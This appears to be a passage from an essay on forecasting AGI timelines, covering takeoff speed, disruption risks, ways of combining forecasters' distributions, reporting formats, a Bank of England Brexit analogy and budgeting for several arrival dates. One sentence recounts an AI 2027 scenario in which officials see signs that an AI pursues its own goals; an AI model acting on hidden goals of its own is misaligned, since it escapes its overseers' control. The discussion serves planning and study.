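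The increase so far seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI was not clearly making engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speedup, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think that speedup is very likely overstated, and the effect on research as a whole should be smaller still.

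However, the gap between 9% and 15% is not very reassuring. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. If the first 8 points had added nothing and the last 8 had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 17%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%.

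An acceleration can also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and give the example of a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the compute, reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. The doubling ratio b would begin below 1 and later rise above it. Better algorithms may also need more training compute before they are useful, in which case they would have little effect until companies had built enough data centres. A model that draws one constant value of b for each run misses these outcomes, which could add to the middle of the distribution.

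In a separate note on the paper (METR, 2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two METR researchers who co-wrote it, listed several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and of compute for training and experiments. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They also called the calibration very loose. Its estimate falls below the threshold but is too rough to justify assigning all the probability to a fizzle.

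Observing fast progress would not settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "reproduction number" for AI, similar to that of an infectious disease, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When this number is above 1, improvements amplify each other over successive development cycles. AI development can pass this point before any acceleration is visible, and it can also be very fast without passing it. In the doubling example, the first three doublings take 11 months if b is 0.9 and 13 months if it is 1.1. That difference would be hard to detect, but after ten doublings the totals are 26 and 64 months.

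A fizzle can still involve enormous progress. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out research taste and assumes that AI never fully automates AI research. Software efficiency therefore grows more slowly than exponentially, but in most simulations research output still increases 300 to 3,000 times by 2035, or roughly eight to twelve doublings. Much of this comes from growth in compute. The model is meant to forecast when AI research becomes automated, and Thomas Kwa, who wrote the paper, warns that takeoff could be faster if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

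### Disruption during takeoff

None of these takeoff models includes a separate scenario for a disruption. Kwa concludes that superhuman AI researchers will arrive before 2036, explicitly assuming that progress doesn't stall and isn't deliberately slowed. Cunningham and colleagues think political and social barriers could stop an acceleration completely, but leave them out of the calculation. They mention that local opposition in the United States ended at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

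If the yearly risk of disruption is a constant 5%, a takeoff of ten doublings has about a 5% chance of being disrupted when b = 0.7 and a 36% chance when b = 1.2. Adding this risk would therefore spread the slow group even further into the future and leave most of the fast group unchanged.

A chip shortage would widen the difference between fast and slow takeoffs. A takeoff driven by better software could continue, at least for a while, on the chips companies already have. A slower takeoff may need new chips, so a blockade of Taiwan could turn a ten-year takeoff into a much longer one. Compute growth made the December 2025 model less binary, and a shortage would partly undo that effect.

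The risk may vary with AI progress itself. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, company and government officials see signs that the AI has its own goals and vote to slow down. Lifland told AXRP that the team had also tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on a two- or three-month slowdown being enough to make the AI safe, but found it hard to make the necessary geopolitical assumptions realistic. The takeoff simulation doesn't include a probability that the slowdown in the story happens.

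Even a short pause could matter in a fast takeoff. With b = 0.7 and a first doubling of four months, the tenth doubling takes about five days. An eleven-day halt, the length of OpenAI's pause in September 2026, would give people more than twice that time to react but would barely delay superintelligence.

### Early arrival and fast takeoff

Forecasters can date superintelligence by adding the length of takeoff to its start date, but they can't draw the two independently if early starts tend to come with fast takeoffs. Suppose an Automated Coder is equally likely to arrive in 2029 or 2039, and takeoff then lasts either one year or ten. If the chance of a one-year takeoff is 50% after the 2029 arrival and 10% after the 2039 one, it is 30% overall.

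| Superintelligence arrives | With the connection | Drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 15% |
| 2039 | 25% | 35% |
| 2040 | 5% | 15% |
| 2049 | 45% | 35% |

Drawing them separately gives the right distribution for each part, but too little probability to both the earliest and the latest dates for superintelligence.

In the AI Futures Project's model, takeoff speed is correlated with when a superhuman coder arrives. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a doubling ratio lower than the older model's, compared with 17% of all simulations. One reason is that some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after the milestone. The project also assumed a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly its research taste improves, so the result is partly built in. The older forecast's one-year median applies only if a superhuman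 coder arrives in March 2027, so it would be a poor guide to takeoff after a much later date.

Disruptions before takeoff complicate this further. If the risk of disruption is 5% a year from 2026, the 2029 futures in the example are more likely to escape it than the 2039 ones, so the share of fast takeoffs among undisturbed futures rises from 30% to 35%. And if a treaty halts AI development for ten years and moves a future from 2029 to 2039, its chance of a fast takeoff should not automatically fall to 10%. The 10% applies to futures in which AI came late because the research was hard, and a treaty delays AI without making the research harder.

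Kokotajlo doubts the correlation. He suspects that if AGI takes longer, takeoff might be extremely fast, because companies will have accumulated huge amounts of compute by then. The first methods to reach the milestone might also use compute inefficiently, which would leave much room for quick improvement. In December 2025 he had not settled the question, and he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

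If he is right, the cause of a delay matters even more. If a ban on training large models left chip factories running, takeoff could be faster once the ban ended. A war that destroyed those factories could delay AGI by just as long but make takeoff slower. Each disruption branch therefore needs its own joint distribution of arrival dates and takeoff lengths.

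## Combining forecasters and reporting the result

A mixture can also come from combining the forecasts of people who disagree, with each forecaster's curve as a branch. Suppose one forecaster's curve is the baseline branch of the invented example, with a median of 5 years, and another's is the disruption branch, with a median of 30 years. A reader who trusts them equally could combine their forecasts in several ways, and the results differ a lot.

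### Averaging probabilities or averaging percentiles

The reader could average the probabilities that the two forecasters give for each date. One gives a 92% chance that AGI arrives by year 10 and the other gives 0.3%, so the average is 46%. This is the mixture formula with a weight of 50% on each forecaster. The reader could instead average the dates that the two give for each percentile, so medians of 5 and 30 years become a median of 17.5 years.

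| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 2.6 years | 5 years | 9.5 years | 3 years |
| Second forecaster | 18 years | 30 years | 50 years | 14 years |
| Average of probabilities | 3.3 years | 13.5 years | 42 years | 17 years |
| Average of percentiles | 10 years | 17.5 years | 30 years | 8 years |

Both combined medians fall outside both forecasters' 80% intervals, so neither median is a good guess in either forecaster's view. But averaging probabilities gives an interval wide enough to include most of what each forecaster expects. Averaging percentiles gives an 80% interval of 10 to 30 years. The first forecaster gives that range less than a 10% chance, and the second gives it about 50%. The percentile-averaged distribution peaks at about 15 years, close to the low point between the two peaks of the probability-averaged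 distribution.

Two normal curves show why this happens. If they have means a and b and the same standard deviation s, each percentile lies a fixed number of standard deviations, z, from its own mean. The average of the two dates is

(a + b)/2 + z × s,

which describes a normal curve of the original width, however far apart a and b are. The disagreement has moved the centre and left no other trace. Averaging probabilities gives a variance of s² + (a − b)²/4, so the combined forecast gets wider as the forecasters move apart.

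Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that averaging probabilities and averaging percentiles always give the same mean (19 years in this example), and that averaging percentiles always gives the lower variance. They see the lower variance as a possible advantage, and compare the methods on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Taylor and Meng likewise describe it as a significant problem that averaging probabilities tends to spread out the combined forecast. If every forecaster is well calibrated and they differ only because each has seen different evidence, averaging their probabilities gives a forecast that is too wide. Different teams' COVID-19 forecasts were combined by percentile for a shared forecasting hub.

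The evidence on accuracy is mixed, however. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) tested percentile averages on data from 49 studies of expert judgement. The averages were the most informative of the three kinds of combination compared, but a standard test rejected their statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 28 of the studies, and at the 0.1% level in 15.

For AGI timelines, averaging probabilities seems the better default. The two forecasters in the example disagree about whether a disruption such as a war will happen, and a compromise forecast of year 17 describes neither case. Averaging probabilities represents a reader who thinks one of the two is right but doesn't know which. Forecasters of next year's inflation, by contrast, mostly differ by small amounts about one process, so a compromise between them is often sensible.

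A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme probabilities more influence. In the example, the combined chance of AGI by year 10 drops from 46% to 15%, because the method treats the second forecaster's 0.3% as very strong evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against this method for someone who has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another and can't tell whom to trust. The geometric method gives 3.2% in that case, compared with 5.5% for the plain average. Giving extreme probabilities more influence makes sense only if the people who state them have good reasons for being so sure, which is doubtful for a date decades away.

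### How surveys and forecasting sites combine answers

The AI Impacts survey averages probabilities. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points, such as the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points and then averaged the fitted probabilities at each date. The published curve is an equally weighted mixture of the respondents' distributions, so minority views still affect it.

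The fitting step loses some information, though. A gamma curve has at most one peak and always climbs to 100%, so it can't represent a respondent who expects either early success or a long delay, or one who thinks the milestone may never be reached. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the example of a respondent who thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years. The fitted curve gave 99.98%, leaving a 0.02% chance, instead of 10%, that the milestone would come later or never. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that matched every answer exactly, the combined result barely changed. Bad fits therefore matter more for studying individual respondents than for the headline figures.

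Adamczewski also found that one large group of respondents gave the full automation of labour almost no chance by 2080 or 2100, while another large group thought it almost certain by then. Under the survey's own method, full automation doesn't reach an 80% chance until 2843, because the doubters keep the average probability below 80% for centuries. Opinion was less polarised on the question about high-level machine intelligence.

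Adamczewski preferred to take the median of the respondents' probabilities at each date, mainly because this gives the same result as taking the median of their years. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* adds that medians are better calibrated than means when experts are independent and individually well calibrated. Pooling both automation questions with the median, Adamczewski got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He had very low confidence that the median was an improvement. It can also drop a minority's scenario from a mixture, which is a serious fault. If two forecasters hold the baseline and a third holds the disruption branch, the median probability at every date is exactly the baseline's, and the third forecaster has no effect on the result.

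Metaculus describes its community prediction as a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. If the site combines curves over dates the same way it combines single probabilities, a minority that expects a long delay could disappear from the combined forecast. An individual user, however, can build a curve from up to five weighted components and, on many questions, put probability beyond the last date shown. One person can therefore enter a forecast with two peaks and some probability that the event never happens.

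Ord suggests a simpler combination. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, each drew a curve for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Ord thinks mixing the three would give a reader a reasonable forecast. The three medians were very different, but the curves had similar shapes and overlapped a lot, so the mixture would probably have one broad peak. Ord argues for broad forecasts because well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that they see the evidence more clearly than most of those people.

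Mixing published forecasts works only if they answer the same question. One curve may assume that nobody slows AI development while another allows for wars and treaties, so their average has no clear condition. The forecasts may also not be independent. A commenter on Ord's argument explained that he usually states roughly the view he held before deferring to other people, because forecasters who defer to each other can create a false consensus. After deferring, his distribution is a bit wider and its median is later. If everyone on a panel has already moved towards the others, the mixture will show less disagreement than there really is.

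### What a usable report contains

A forecaster could report the invented example like this:

| Item | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Milestone | AGI, with its definition |
| Conditions | None, since every branch counts at its weight |
| No major disruption | 60%, with a median of 5 years |
| Disruption that delays AGI | 35%, with a median of 30 years |
| AGI never arrives | 5% |
| Chance of arrival within 5, 10, 20 and 40 years | 30%, 55%, 65% and 87% |

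This takes up little more space than a median and an interval, and lets readers replace the parts they disagree with. Someone who thinks a disruption is only 15% likely, and adds the difference to the baseline's probability, can calculate that the chance of AGI within 10 years rises from 55% to 73%. They couldn't do this with only "8 years" and the ends of an 80% interval. Cumulative probabilities at fixed dates also make forecasts easier to compare and score, because they don't depend on how each forecaster defined the scenarios.

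The dates should suit the people who will use them. Ord divided Kokotajlo's curve for TED-AI by US presidential term:

| Term in which TED-AI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later or never | 24% |

No single term has even a 50% chance. The next term is the most likely, but Ord warns against planning only for that one, since a government that did so would be unprepared if AI came early and would not use the extra time if it came late. The comparison also depends on where the divisions fall. Less than three years of the current term remained when Ord made it, so the chance per year was slightly higher in the current term than in the next, even though the current term's total was smaller.

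When there is room for only one sentence, Adamczewski recommends giving two points instead of the median year. For the survey, he would say that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. Ord similarly suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Two points are better than one, but they still don't show the gap between two camps. Adamczewski's shortest version, that automation is "most likely" between the two dates, would be misleading for the invented example. It would describe AGI as most likely between 4 and 32 years from now, although there is only a 10% chance that it arrives between years 10 and 20.

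A combined forecast should also show how far its contributors disagree. For 2048, the middle half of Adamczewski's experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. A reader who sees only the combined 20% could easily think most experts gave a similar probability.

It is less clear how much detail readers can take in. Ord believes that almost everyone who hears "4 years" understands it as 3 to 5 years. In the discussion of his argument, one person recommended publishing three or five percentiles, as American colleges do for the test scores of the students they admit. Another thought that three numbers would confuse more than 90% of the people he knew. These are all impressions, and none of them cited an experiment in which readers saw the same forecast in different formats. A two-peaked curve might be even harder to understand than an interval, which is a reason to describe the branches in words.

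The right summary also depends on what is being forecast. In 2022, 203 Metaculus users predicted how many people would catch monkeypox that year, and the site's headline figure was the median of their combined curve, about 248,000. *Metaculus and medians* calls this four to seven times too low, because a small chance of a huge outbreak adds a lot to the expected number of cases. For an arrival date, most people care more about the median than the mean, but they can also overlook an unlikely but very important outcome by looking only at the median.

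### The Bank of England's Brexit forecasts

Economic forecasters faced a similar problem before Britain left the European Union. Britain might leave with or without a deal, and the economy would develop very differently in each case. According to MNI's *BoE forecasts to assume average Brexit for now*, the Bank of England planned in November 2018 to base its forecasts on an average of the possible outcomes, which MNI described as "guaranteed not to occur". The Bank would change its approach only if one scenario became overwhelmingly likely.

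The forecasts in the Bank of England's *Prospects for inflation* assume a smooth transition to the average of a range of possible trading relationships. This assumption is both a condition and an average, since it excludes an abrupt exit and then averages the remaining possibilities. By August 2019, betting markets put the chance of leaving the EU without a deal at around 35% and rising, according to ITV's *Bank of England predicts one in three chance of recession* (2019). The Bank had said that leaving without a deal would lead to a weaker pound, higher inflation and slower growth, but it did not estimate the probability of this outcome and left it out of its forecasts.

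However, the Bank of England's forecasts also used market prices, which reflected the possibility of no deal. Suppose the pound would be worth $1.30 after a deal and $1.10 without one. With a 35% chance of no deal, it would trade at about $1.23. A forecast that assumes a deal but uses $1.23 has an exchange rate that would not occur in either case. The Bank admitted the inconsistency. The pound and market interest rates would probably rise if Brexit went smoothly, and the Bank's *Explore the Inflation Report* concludes that a consistent forecast would have somewhat lower growth and inflation.

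Later events supported this explanation. The pound rose by around 4% in three months as a no-deal departure came to seem less likely. The Bank of England's *The economic outlook* acknowledges that the pound's earlier weakness had pushed up the Bank's projections for growth and inflation. The published forecasts had therefore been too high for the scenario they were based on.

Someone forecasting AI timelines might assume that there will be no war over Taiwan, but estimate future computing power from chip companies' share prices or investment plans, which probably allow for some risk of war. The baseline date would then be slightly too late, and adding a separate war branch would count part of the risk twice. A report should therefore list the conditions behind its inputs as well as those behind the final date.

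### Planning for one date or for several

The choice of summary matters most when somebody acts on it. Suppose a government can fund preparations for AGI, and any plan that takes T years to complete becomes outdated after another T years, because the technology and the politics have changed too much. The government in the invented example could spend its whole budget on one of three plans:

| Plan | Useful if AGI arrives in | Chance |
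|---|---|---|
| Three-year plan | Years 3 to 6 | 29% |
| Six-year plan | Years 6 to 12 | 19% |
| Twenty-year plan | Years 20 to 40 | 21% |

A government that plans around the median, 8 years, would choose the six-year plan, which is the least likely of the three to be useful. Splitting the budget equally between the three-year and twenty-year plans does better. If half the money achieves half as much, the government can expect 25% of the full benefit, compared with 19% from the six-year plan. If half the money achieves 70% as much, because the most valuable work comes first, it can expect 36%.

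Spending everything on the three-year plan gives 29%, though, and the hedge does better only if half the budget achieves more than about 58% of what the whole budget would. A government could also start with the three-year plan and a small part of the twenty-year one, then move money as it learned which branch it was in.

### Long projects and short timelines

Ord makes a related argument about what individuals should work on. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for an early arrival, but that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on it rather than just hedging against it. They may therefore neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as books, new organisations and new fields of research.

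His example is a book that needs about five years to be planned, published and read widely enough to matter. He gives transformative AI roughly a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. That loss is small given that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. If a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. Long projects can also grow. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined.

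The size of the loss depends on the forecast. In the invented example, AGI has a 30% chance of arriving within five years, so the book would keep 70% of its value, or 65% if it would also be useless in futures where AGI never arrives. The commenter who tries not to defer to others gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. On his numbers, a five-year project loses about half its value if it has to be finished before AI research is fully automated.

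That commenter accepts much of Ord's argument for broad timelines but thinks most people should still concentrate on early dates, because work aimed at them has more leverage. He argues that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, that the near future is easier to plan for because it resembles the present, and that an early arrival is probably more dangerous. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at long timelines would be if AI comes early. Ord agrees that work on safety and governance is more valuable now because it is neglected, and that this sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late.

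The planning example shows how much leverage the reply needs. Suppose that half the money achieves 70% as much, and that preparation does L times as much good in years 3 to 6 as in years 20 to 40. The expected benefits are then

0.29 × L for the three-year plan alone, and
0.7 × (0.29 × L + 0.21) for the equal split.

The three-year plan alone beats an equal split when L is above about 1.7, and L could easily be that high if early AGI really is both more dangerous and more neglected. But an unequal split can do better than either. If the benefit of each plan grows with the square root of the money spent on it, which is roughly what the 70% implies, the best division at L = 1.7 still puts about 16% into the twenty-year plan. The leverage argument therefore supports giving short timelines more weight than their probability alone would justify, as Ord recommends to governments, but not all the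 weight.

Ord adds that a late arrival would happen in a very different world. By 2035 the leading companies might have changed, China might have invaded Taiwan or overtaken the West in chips, and unemployment caused by AI might have transformed public opinion. Work aimed at a late arrival should therefore depend less on today's politicians and technology. This applies especially to the disruption branch, where a war or a treaty would be one of the changes.

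### Scenarios or probabilities

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Military planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to do the same for AI. They recommend that governments look for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and poorly prepared for, and decide in advance which observations would make them reassess. Suggested triggers include AI completing multi-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research.

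There are good reasons for this advice. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as fairly robust signals, but specific timeline predictions as weak ones, because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. People with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions, and a planner who waits for them to agree could still be waiting when AGI arrives.

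But a government can't decide how to divide its money from scenarios alone. Deciding that a scenario is plausible enough to plan for is already a judgement about its probability, but one that nobody else can check. A list that contains AGI in 2028, AGI in 2050 and a permanent ban gives no reason to spend more on one than on another, and an official can choose whichever is most convenient. Ord compares such an official to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as usual because the experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt.

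Sarma and colleagues argue that governments underuse forecasts partly because a figure such as 20% doesn't show whether any policy would change it. They don't reject probabilities altogether, but recommend conditional questions about how timelines would differ under different policies. A forecast divided into branches can help answer such questions. For example, a government considering a treaty to pause AI could compare the forecast dates with and without one.

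The usual objection to publishing weights is that a number can make a guess look like a measurement, since nobody can know that the chance of disruption is 35% and not 30% or 45%. The best answer is to vary the weight and see whether the decision changes. Suppose again that half the money achieves 70% as much, and keep the never branch at 5%. The split between the three-year and twenty-year plans then beats the six-year plan whatever weight the baseline has, so a planner can reject the six-year plan without settling how likely disruption is. The choice between the split and the three-year plan alone changes when the baseline reaches about 71%. Whether the baseline is 60% or 63% therefore doesn't affect the decision, but a forecaster who says 60% and could easily be persuaded of 75% should tell the government so, because that difference would change what it ought to do.
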